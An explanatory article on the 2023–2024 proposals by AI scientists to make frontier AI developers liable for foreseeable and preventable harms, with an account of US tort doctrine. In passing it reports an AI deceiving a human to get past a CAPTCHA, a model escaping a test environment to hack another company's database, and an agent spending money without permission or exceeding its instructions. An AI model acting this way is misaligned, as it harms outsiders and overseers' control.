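# The 2023–2024 call by AI scientists to make frontier AI developers liable for foreseeable harms

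## How the law makes companies pay for harm

In October 2023, a group of 24 scientists and scholars, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. It asked governments to hold the companies behind the most powerful AI models legally accountable for harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues kept the request in the revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. Their wording is close to that of tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from whoever is responsible for the injury. American tort law already makes companies pay for some foreseeable harms, so how much the scientists were asking for depends on what it covers now.

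The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that harms a person or property in a way the law recognises. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. Judges made most of it case by case, and legislatures added statutes later. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that tort liability applies to any activity unless a statute removes it, and that no American statute removes it for software in general.

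Most of the legal doctrine in the debate over AI liability is American. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) discuss the law of the 50 US states. They expect many of their points to hold in Britain and Canada, which share the common-law tradition of judge-made rules, but only some to hold in countries such as Germany and France, where tort law is based on a civil code.

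### Negligence: paying for carelessness

Suppose a woman driving a delivery van glances at her phone, fails to see a cyclist and knocks him down, breaking his leg and wrecking his bicycle. If he sues her for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, he has to prove four things.

1. **Duty.** The driver owed him care. Motorists owe reasonable care to everyone else on the road, and the cyclist needs no agreement with her to benefit from it.
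2. **Breach.** She fell short of that care by looking at the phone. Courts have a test for how much care is reasonable, and in harder cases the whole dispute can turn on it.
3. **Causation.** He must show that the collision would not have happened but for the glance at the phone. If he swerved so late that an attentive driver would have hit him too, his claim fails. The link must also be reasonably direct: a defendant typically answers only for injuries that she could reasonably have anticipated, so a shopkeeper across town whose parcel never arrived has little hope.
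4. **Damage.** He suffered an injury of a kind that the law compensates. A broken leg and a broken bicycle qualify. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.

The cyclist can probably also sue the delivery company, because employers are ordinarily liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School and one of the three writers just mentioned, published *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 2026. It concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Under negligence law, a company that carelessly develops, stores or releases a model may have to pay if the model then injures people or damages property.

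A claim that looks strong can still fail on any one of the four elements. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's carelessness and defrauds a customer. Under present negligence doctrine, the customer would recover nothing from the developer, because she has lost only money and the law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours stricter rules, argues in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in the magazine Noema, that developers are liable at present only if they skipped a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the injury. On his reading, a company that ran all the standard tests before release would probably owe nothing if a user then got round the safeguards and did harm, though courts had decided almost nothing about general-purpose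 models when he wrote.

### Liability without carelessness, and damages beyond the loss

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. If the van driver's employer stored explosives in a depot among houses and they went off and injured the cyclist, the company would have to pay even if it had taken every known precaution. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas and keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are slow to add to this list. They think developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify one day, but they go no further than that.

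If instead the driver is watching the road and brakes in time, but the brakes fail because of a defective part, the cyclist has a claim in product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. According to the Congressional Research Service, he generally has to prove that the defendant was a commercial seller and sold the product, that the product was already defective when it was sold, and that the defect caused his injury. He does not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against such a loss more easily than the injured person can.

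Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which lawyers often call strict, as a mixture of rules that ignore fault and rules that look much like negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state. Whether it covers AI at all is uncertain, because software may be a service rather than a product, and only ordinary negligence applies to services. As Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, US courts have usually treated software as a service. A year later, Ramakrishnan still found no state court that had clearly settled the question.

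Punitive damages are a sum beyond the victim's loss that a court awards to punish the defendant or deter others. Normally the cyclist receives only compensatory damages, which aim to put him back where he was before the crash. If the crash did $3,000 of damage to his property, he gets $3,000, plus his medical costs and perhaps a sum for pain. But if the delivery company had known for months that the van's brakes were failing and kept sending it out to save on repairs, a court might add punitive damages. American courts reserve them for egregious conduct, and constitutional and statutory limits may cap them. Some writers on AI want to use them differently, as a response to disasters so large that the company responsible could never pay for them.

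The distinction between negligence and strict liability matters most for the scientists' request. A developer would normally not be liable under negligence law for a harm it could not have foreseen, or could not have prevented with reasonable care, but it might be under strict liability. In their consensus paper, the scientists stayed close to negligence by asking for accountability for harms that were both foreseeable and preventable. Most scholars of AI liability have gone further, according to Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence. They have assumed that negligence is a poor fit and argued for replacing it, wholly or largely, with alternatives such as strict liability or product liability.

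### Compensation and deterrence

The two main purposes of liability are to compensate people for their injuries and to deter conduct that would injure them. The Congressional Research Service counts punishment as a third. Haykel recounts a small case that illustrates compensation. In November 2022, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline refused his claim because its policy required him to ask beforehand. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, which found in February 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for what it told customers on its website, including through its chatbot.

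The law can compensate victims without making anybody more careful. Haykel also describes no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly regardless of who was to blame. Such a scheme may be better than a lawsuit at getting money to the injured, but whether it also makes anybody more careful depends on who finances it and on what terms.

The economic argument for deterrence is that a firm weighs the costs and gains that fall on itself, so if the harm it does falls on others, it will take too many risks and spend too little on safety. Making the firm pay for the harm corrects this. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million loss to outsiders from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $5 million to $1 million. Society would save $4 million in expected losses for $2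 million spent, but the developer has a financial reason to buy the safeguard only if it expects to pay for the harm.

Negligence and strict liability give the firm the same reason to buy this safeguard, as long as a court would consider it careless to leave it out. They differ over who bears the $1 million of expected loss that remains. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the victims bear the loss. Strict liability makes the developer pay for it, which gives the developer a reason to look for further precautions that no court would have thought to require, or to drop the product if it is not worth the risk.

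That last incentive can also lead a developer to drop a beneficial product. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer does not collect all the benefits of its model, just as it does not bear all the harms. For example, a product might earn the firm $500,000 after it has paid for the safeguard, and give the public $3 million in benefits for which nobody pays the firm. If the firm expected a liability bill of $1 million, it would drop the product, even though the product does far more good than harm. How much this matters for real models depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. The objection is a serious reason to hesitate over strict liability, but the basic argument for deterrence still holds, because a developer that pays for none of the harm has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, apart from its reputation with customers.

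Little direct evidence shows that the threat of lawsuits already makes AI companies safer. Ramakrishnan notes that much of the industry takes some of the risks seriously, and cites Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay the public release of a model because of its hacking abilities, but he says only that exposure to tort liability is "perhaps partly" the reason. The threat also depends on victims being willing to sue. If gathering evidence against a developer costs more than a claim is likely to recover, victims may not sue or may settle for little, which reduces what the developer can expect to pay.

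### Rules before harm and liability after it

A liability case begins after somebody is hurt, but much of safety law applies earlier. The van driver needed a licence before she could drive, the van may have had to pass an inspection, and her employer may have to report accidents to an official body. An authority can enforce these rules against people who have never injured anyone. Lawyers call them *ex ante* rules and call liability an *ex post* remedy.

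For AI, rules of this kind could require a developer to tell the government about a model (registration) or to get its permission before building or releasing one (licensing). In the consensus paper, Bengio and colleagues asked for both, as well as for liability. In the revised version, they wanted regulators to require the registration of key information on frontier systems and the reporting of incidents, and governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems.

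Safety rules also affect lawsuits. If the driver was breaking a law against using a phone at the wheel, a court will often treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The same would apply to a developer that ignored a safety statute, provided the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Courts also give weight to industry standards, so a developer that skips a test its competitors all run has weakened its defence. Obeying the rules usually doesn't protect a developer completely. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. How much legal protection lawmakers should give AI developers for compliance is disputed. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed two related questions as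 unresolved: how regulation before harm should relate to liability after it, and whether liability should be fault-based or strict.

### Frontier models, open weights and the people who never signed up

The scientists had only a few companies in mind. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Bengio and colleagues described the frontier as "the few most powerful systems", trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the leading developers. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government can monitor a handful of large firms without greatly expanding its own staff and expertise.

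A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training on data and which determine how the model responds to an input. Most frontier developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers use the model through a website or a software connection. The developer can then watch for suspicious requests, correct faults and cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. This helps outside researchers a great deal, but anyone with modest technical skill can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

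Either sort of model can hurt people who have never dealt with its developer, whereas Moffatt had bought a ticket from the airline he took to the tribunal. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a criminal who uses a poorly safeguarded AI system to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and does millions of dollars of damage. The owners of those machines have no contract with the company that built the system, so contract law gives them no claim. Tort law might, because a company owes a duty of care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. The victims would still have to trace the damage to the model and show that the developer had been careless about misuse, and both could be hard.

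*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, similarly found that they assigned primary responsibility for most risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while the people they considered most vulnerable were largely outside these groups. These opinions about who ought to act do not determine who is liable in court.

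An AI developer can harm an outsider without having a customer or releasing a model. In July 2026, as Ramakrishnan recounts, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into the online database of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Product liability generally depends on a commercial sale, and OpenAI sold nothing in that test, so a negligence claim would fit the facts better.

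## What the scientists' statements said about liability

Seven months before the consensus paper, many AI researchers signed an open letter that mentioned liability. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded.

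The signatories also listed seven things that AI governance should include at a minimum. The fifth was "liability for AI-caused harm". They did not specify who should pay, or whether a developer should pay even if it had been careful. Read literally, the phrase covers any harm that an AI system causes, which is broader than anything in the consensus paper, but a four-word list item is weak evidence that the signatories wanted liability that broad.

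Fortune (2023) reported the item as a call for governments to enact liability rules, although the signatories had asked AI developers to work on it with policymakers. BCLI (2023), a law reform institute in British Columbia, also noticed the phrase, but it was already preparing a consultation paper on tort remedies for harm from AI, so at least some lawyers were working on the question independently of the scientists.

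### The policy brief and the Senate hearing

The Future of Life Institute made a more detailed proposal three weeks after the letter, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief dated 12 April. It recommended, as a minimum, holding developers of general-purpose AI and of AI likely to serve critical functions strictly liable for harm to individuals, property, communities and society.

The institute also wanted developers and the companies that deploy their systems to be jointly and severally liable wherever the developer had authorised the deployment, even implicitly. A victim could then recover the whole loss from either company, and the two would settle their shares between themselves. For example, if a clinic built a booking assistant on a developer's model and the assistant leaked patients' records, the patients could recover their whole loss from the developer, even if the clinic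 had gone bankrupt.

The argument for strict liability was that AI systems are unpredictable. Developers do not fully understand how their systems will behave, some systems keep learning after they are sold, and customers use them in ways nobody planned. The institute cited an incident from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, in which the model deceived a human into getting it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When such a system causes harm, it may be hard to tell whether the developer, deployer, owner or user was at fault. Under strict liability, the victim would not need to prove fault.

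The institute's reasoning did not entirely match its recommendation. Just before asking for strict liability, it wrote that the law should impose a financial cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence.

The brief opens with quotations from several AI researchers, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who later co-wrote the consensus paper. Both argued for caution and better safety checks, and neither mentioned liability. The request for strict liability came from the institute, and the quotations are not evidence that either scientist supported it.

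On 25 July 2023, Bengio and Russell testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) mentioned liability once, in a parenthesis. He asked what incentives, "including liability and regulations", the designers and owners of powerful AI systems have to act with care. Near the end he listed twelve more specific policies, including licences and registration, but none concerned liability. For systems with dangerous capabilities, he wanted restrictions or prohibitions backed by criminal law.

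Part of the testimony suggests why liability had such a small place in it. Bengio warned that a "reactive approach" to AI systems with badly specified goals could be extremely harmful, because society may have only a few chances to get superhuman AI right. He was writing about engineers who patch faults one at a time, but the point applies equally to liability, which provides a remedy after somebody is hurt. Russell (2023) proposed basic safety requirements in the executive summary of *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, and wanted violations to lead to removal from the market, which a regulator could order without waiting for a victim to sue.

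### October 2023: "accountable" and "liable"

Three months later, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, addressed liability in one sentence. It said regulators should make the companies that develop or own frontier AI "legally accountable" when their models cause harm, provided the harm "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". The sentence appears in a passage on AI systems with hazardous capabilities, after a request for safety standards that depend on what a model can do. The scientists argued on economic grounds that, without such governance, companies may reap the rewards of AI and leave society to deal with the consequences, like manufacturers that cut costs by releasing waste into rivers.

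This request was narrower than the institute's. It covered only the developers and owners of frontier models, and it excluded harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. The scientists did not explain why they didn't ask for strict liability.

The 24 authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize (Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao), as well as the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. One co-author, commenting on a forum where the text appeared, liked that academics from China and the West had written it "with no participation from industry". According to the disclosures in the 2024 version, however, three authors had or soon acquired ties to companies that the liability sentence would cover. Jeff Clune was by then an adviser to Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan had joined the same company after the group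 wrote the manuscript. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at the University of Toronto, had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023.

Mukherjee (2023), in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, a Reuters report of 24 October, quoted a second version of the sentence from a letter whose named signatories had all co-written the paper. The signatories wanted governments to "mandate that companies are legally liable" for harms from their frontier systems. The letter repeated the condition about foreseeing and preventing harms word for word, so the standard for liability was the same.

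The other changes made the demand sound firmer. A company can be "accountable" to a regulator by paying a fine or losing a permit, while "liable" more naturally suggests a duty to pay for the damage. Asking governments to mandate liability also suggests legislation, whereas the paper had addressed regulators, who usually work within powers a legislature has given them.

Mukherjee's headline and opening paragraph were about the scientists' call for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Liability came second. Further down, Mukherjee reported that some companies, which he did not name, had objected to high compliance costs and "disproportionate liability risks". This remark follows a passage on earlier warnings and the call for a pause, so the companies were probably objecting to the general push for regulation,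 not to the scientists' statement on liability.

The companies' objection was stronger against the institute's proposal than against the scientists'. Under the scientists' proposal, a developer would pay only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, so it could limit what it owed by taking care. The strict rule in the institute's April brief would give it much less control, especially as the brief extended to harm to "communities" and "society", which has no obvious upper limit.

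Russell's reply in the same report addressed regulation but not the worry about liability. He called the complaint that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies did, which may answer the worry about compliance costs.

A week later, several of the same people signed a statement in which they did not call for liability. It came out of the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the meeting, according to the press release that carried the text, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). In the statement, IDAIS (2023) recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability,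 independent audits, and "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them.

The 19 signatories included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and six people who had also co-written the consensus paper, Hadfield among them. Those six are unlikely to have all changed their minds about liability within a week. The signatories gave no reason for leaving it out, but they may have thought it didn't belong in an international statement because tort law differs so much between countries. Still, the demands for registration and for a third of research budgets appear in both texts, while liability appears only in the paper, so it seems to have been a secondary demand, at least for this group.

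### What the 2024 version added

*Science* published the revised paper on 20 May 2024. The authors kept the October standard and added to it in several places.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 24 | 25, with the addition of Trevor Darrell of Berkeley |
| Harms | Those that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented" | The same, including harms that foreseeably arise from deploying systems whose behaviour developers cannot predict |
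| Existing liability law | No mention | Regulators should clarify the responsibilities it creates |
| Safety claims | No mention | Governments should hold developers liable if the claims "are later falsified" |
| Measures alongside liability | Safety standards | "Consequential evaluations and safety cases" |

The October 2023 text could be read as asking for a new legal duty. In the 2024 version, Bengio and colleagues started from existing law. That approach is more modest, since the problem with existing law is often that nobody knows how far developers' duties go. For example, no one can yet say with confidence how much a developer must do to stop criminals from misusing its model. A regulator could publish standards of good practice for courts to consider, but US states would still have final authority over most tort law.

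The request is also a little broader because it refers to existing law. The scientists wanted regulators to clarify "existing liability frameworks", which would ordinarily include product liability, and product liability is partly strict. So although the standard in the second half of the sentence is close to negligence, the first half would leave in place any existing rule that is stricter, as well as any that protects developers.

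The addition about unpredictable systems addresses a weakness in the October wording. Both versions describe AI systems that behave unpredictably in new situations and develop capabilities that their makers discover only after deployment. A developer could have quoted those passages in its defence, arguing that nobody could reasonably foresee what such a system would do.

Suppose a company releases an AI agent that manages customers' computer servers. The company's tests have shown that the agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, for reasons the engineers cannot explain. The agent then deletes a hospital's appointment records. Under the 2024 wording, this harm is foreseeable because the company could have predicted that such an agent would eventually damage somebody's data, even though it could not have predicted this particular deletion.

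The harm must still be one that the company could reasonably have prevented. This is hard to apply when engineers cannot predict the agent's behaviour, because the only sure precaution may be to keep it off the market. If courts always counted that as a reasonable precaution, developers of unpredictable systems would be liable for nearly everything those systems did, which is close to strict liability. The addition would achieve little if courts never counted it. The authors did not choose between these readings.

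The addition also refers only to harms from "deploying" a system, so it would not obviously apply to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was still in a test environment. The general sentence would apply, because it covers harms from a developer's models whether or not they have been deployed.

The largest change concerns safety claims and comes in a different part of the paper. In the 2024 version, the authors wanted developers of frontier AI to make safety cases, as aviation and medical device companies do. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The developer identifies the hazards, describes what it has done about them, and makes claims that others can test. Governments would set the limits on risk, have experts and outside auditors assess the case, and hold the developer liable if its claims were false.

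The scientists did not limit this kind of liability to foreseeable or preventable harms, or even mention harm. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice useful help in making a dangerous virus, and a year later independent researchers show that it can. On a literal reading, the developer is liable even if nobody has been hurt, though it is unclear for what sum or to whom. A tort claim would fail without an injury, so the sanction would have to be something like a fine.

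The clause might help victims a great deal. Instead of proving carelessness, a victim might only have to prove that the developer's claim was wrong, even if the developer made it honestly and after thorough testing. This is the closest the scientists came to liability without fault.

A rule like this could tempt developers to promise as little as possible. A company that claims only that its safeguards "reduce" misuse is hard to prove wrong. The scientists' proposal would partly address this by requiring the developer to show that risks were acceptable, so a vague safety case should fail to persuade the government's experts. That depends on the experts being able to judge the case well, and the scientists doubted that governments could quickly build up the expertise for reliable technical evaluations.

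Liability also depends on records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI companies disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish liability after an accident. They propose a system of safety documentation that draws on the rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Without a system like this, a victim might never learn what the developer had claimed or what evidence it had relied on.

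### Where the wording came from

The authors cited no source for the liability sentence in either version. The nearest citations support a point about the need for governance that matches the size of the risks, two sentences earlier in the October text and one sentence earlier in the 2024 text. Bengio and colleagues gave four references there: a paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and others, a policy brief on the European Union's AI Act, a survey of experts on good safety practice, and a paper by Hadfield and Jack Clark on what they call regulatory markets. None of the four has liability in its title, and the authors cited them for a more general claim, so they are weak evidence of where the standard came from.

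Hadfield herself is a more likely source. She co-wrote six of the 95 works in the 2024 reference list, and she was probably the author best able to recognise "reasonably foreseen" as the language of tort law. But the authors did not say who drafted the sentence, and someone with no legal training could have used the same words.

Much of the scholarship on liability for catastrophic AI harm came too late to have influenced the scientists' statements. Van der Merwe and colleagues' article on tort law and frontier AI appeared on 24 May 2024, four days after the *Science* version of the consensus paper. Kierans and colleagues, writing a year later, cite the scientists. Legal scholars who argue for strict liability or very large punitive damages are therefore making their own case, and it would be a mistake to attribute their arguments to the consensus paper.

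### What the authors left for others to settle

The consensus paper is short, and most of it concerns technical research and regulation. It says regulators should hold developers accountable, but in most countries courts, not regulators, award compensation. Fines normally go to the state, and the injured person still has to sue. The paper does not say whether developers should pay fines, compensation or both.

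The scientists also did not say who would have to prove what in court. In the 2024 version, they placed the "burden of proof" on developers, by which they meant the burden of showing that a plan keeps risks within acceptable limits. An injured person suing for negligence would ordinarily still have to prove every element of the claim.

The statements also did not define "owners". The word could mean a company that buys a model from its developer, or the developer's parent company. The text does not rule out ordinary shareholders either, though that reading would be surprising because company law usually protects them from the company's debts.

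The scientists did not propose compulsory insurance or a cap on damages. Both would matter if a disaster cost more than the developer could pay.

Some of this vagueness may have been necessary for the authors to agree. They worked in several countries with different legal systems, and in the 2024 version they wrote that governance measures had to be politically feasible despite disagreement about how fast AI would advance. A draft law has to be more definite. The July 2026 strict liability model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) gives injured people a right to sue, including through class actions, and lets attorneys general seek civil penalties. It exempts deployers, end users and universities, among others, and voids contracts that would make them cover a frontier developer's losses.

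The scientists' two conditions, that a harm be foreseeable and preventable, also appear in a proposal based on a different rule. In a separate model bill on product liability, also from July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) objects to contracts that shift liability onto companies with little ability to avoid "preventable and foreseeable harms" from the underlying model. The institute uses the phrase to describe harms that a developer is better placed to prevent than its customers are, while Bengio and colleagues had used nearly the same words to limit what a developer should answer for.

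## Harms that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented

If a legislature enacted the standard that Bengio and colleagues proposed, past negligence cases would be the best guide to how courts would apply it, because its two conditions are so close to negligence. Preventability mainly affects whether the defendant breached a duty of care. American courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, how much care was reasonable, and whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness.

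Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote or co-wrote much of the work on negligence and frontier AI, including his 2026 article, the essay with van der Merwe and Anderljung, and a primer for the research organisation RAND, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024). Agreement among these three works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams. Bryan Choi also defends negligence in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), but for a different reason. He thinks most approaches to AI safety concentrate on the technical features of systems, which lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. Negligence law would make courts examine how people designed, tested and maintained the system.

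### How generally to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Suppose a travel company's AI agent cannot find a room for a customer, so it breaks into a hotel's computers and deletes other guests' bookings. The general worry that an agent might break into a computer system is familiar. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined one that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. But nobody could have predicted that this agent would get into this hotel's computers with a password that a receptionist had posted online. The hotel would nearly always lose if it had to show that the developer could have foreseen the exact route, but would nearly always win if it only had to show that agents sometimes do damage.

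Courts usually define foreseeable harm in fairly general terms. According to Choi, exactly how an injury happens does not matter if the defendant should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. He is also unpersuaded by the argument that an AI model is an independent actor whose behaviour breaks the chain of causation. He thinks a developer that could not foresee the specific harm is probably still responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls.

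This rule leaves judges a lot of room to decide how general the "general nature" of a harm is. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and note that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay for it. A statute that copied the scientists' phrase would leave judges the same freedom. A legislature could reduce it by naming the kinds of harm that developers have to guard against, such as break-ins by AI agents or help with biological weapons.

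Earlier incidents and published warnings also make it harder for developers to claim that a harm surprised them. In the report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel mentions that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission, and that the same failure might have allowed much larger losses. After that, OpenAI could hardly call unauthorised spending unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan cites a more serious example. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that point. If someone used that model in an attack, these reports would be strong evidence that the company had foreseen the danger.

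### Harm through somebody else's crime

Many of the worst harms would involve a criminal as well as a developer, and the developer can argue that the criminal alone should be liable. Most American courts do not accept this as a complete defence. According to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, these courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to do harm if that harm was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and others sometimes reject such claims even when it was. The three writers expect that states may disagree about AI as they have about guns.

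Judges have some reason to be reluctant, because many ordinary businesses give dangerous people an opportunity to cause harm. Ramakrishnan quotes an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Car dealers can foresee that some customers will drive irresponsibly, but courts have ruled that dealers do not have to check whether a buyer has a valid licence.

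Ramakrishnan gives two similar examples for AI. One model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a digital wallet and steal its contents. Another makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. Both crimes are foreseeable, but Ramakrishnan finds it highly implausible that the developer should pay for either. The developer would usually not be liable under the scientists' second condition either, because the only way to prevent these crimes would have been to make the first model teach programming badly or the second send email more slowly, and few people would call that a reasonable precaution. A general-purpose model can help with so many crimes that requiring harm to be foreseeable excludes rather few of them, so liability has to be limited mainly by requiring that the harm also be preventable.

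Some people in the industry want a much simpler limit on liability. Ramakrishnan cites Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, who has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse, though he does not say how far their duty should extend. Ng's rule is hard to defend when a criminal uses the underlying model directly, because the victims then have no application maker to sue.

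### How much prevention is reasonable

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for how much care is reasonable, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P has to be how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on better monitoring, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by 0.5 percentage points. The monitoring would avert 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, in expected loss. Since the monitoring costs less than that, the developer is careless if it doesn't buy it.

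The answer depends heavily on the estimate of P. If the monitoring cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would avert $10 million in expected loss, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. The monitoring becomes worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.2 points. In court, each side would call experts to argue about a fraction of a percentage point in the probability of an event that may never have happened before.

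For the largest harms, the Hand test nearly always favours another precaution if it works at all. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. He uses the figures to make a point about companies that could not pay for such a disaster, but they also show how the test applies to each additional precaution.

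| Safety regime | Total cost | Risk that remains | Extra cost of this step | Extra expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step prevents harm far greater than its cost, so a developer that stopped at the advanced regime would be careless. The comprehensive regime would be worth its extra cost even if it cut the risk by only 0.08 percentage points, and nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

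The burden of a precaution can also fall on people other than the developer. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Refusing all such questions might cost the company little but would deprive many people of useful information, so a court that counted only the company's expenses would require too much caution.

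Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. As Ramakrishnan notes, California's standard instructions tell them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The best evidence they have is often what other companies do. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey advise developers to consider precautions such as testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring hosted models for dangerous behaviour, and protecting model weights against theft. A developer can skip a common practice more safely if it does something equally rigorous instead.

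Following common industry practice is not always enough to avoid liability, because a whole industry can be careless. Kierans and colleagues use this point to argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have potential legal weight. Choi agrees that courts can find a common practice unreasonable, but he expects little help from that framework. It lists broad principles such as safety and fairness, leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgment, and states that experts don't agree on how to measure the risks reliably. A claimant who cited it would still have to persuade the jury that a specific precaution was necessary.

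Choi leans towards a different standard, the one courts apply to doctors and lawyers. Under this "customary care" standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established custom of practice, and they may follow a respectable minority school. This would give developers room to try different approaches to safety while the field is unsettled. Choi adds that it would force AI experts to describe their customs in court, and that some practices are so bad that a jury could condemn them without expert help. The drawback is that if all developers neglected a worthwhile precaution, the neglect would be the custom. This problem is more serious for frontier developers than for doctors because only a few companies train frontier models. The scientists proposed liability for harms a developer could reasonably prevent, which is closer to the ordinary standard.

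### Proving carelessness and its effect

A developer usually knows much more than an injured person about what it tested and which warnings it ignored. Ramakrishnan adds that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many independent specialists used to work at frontier companies and may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

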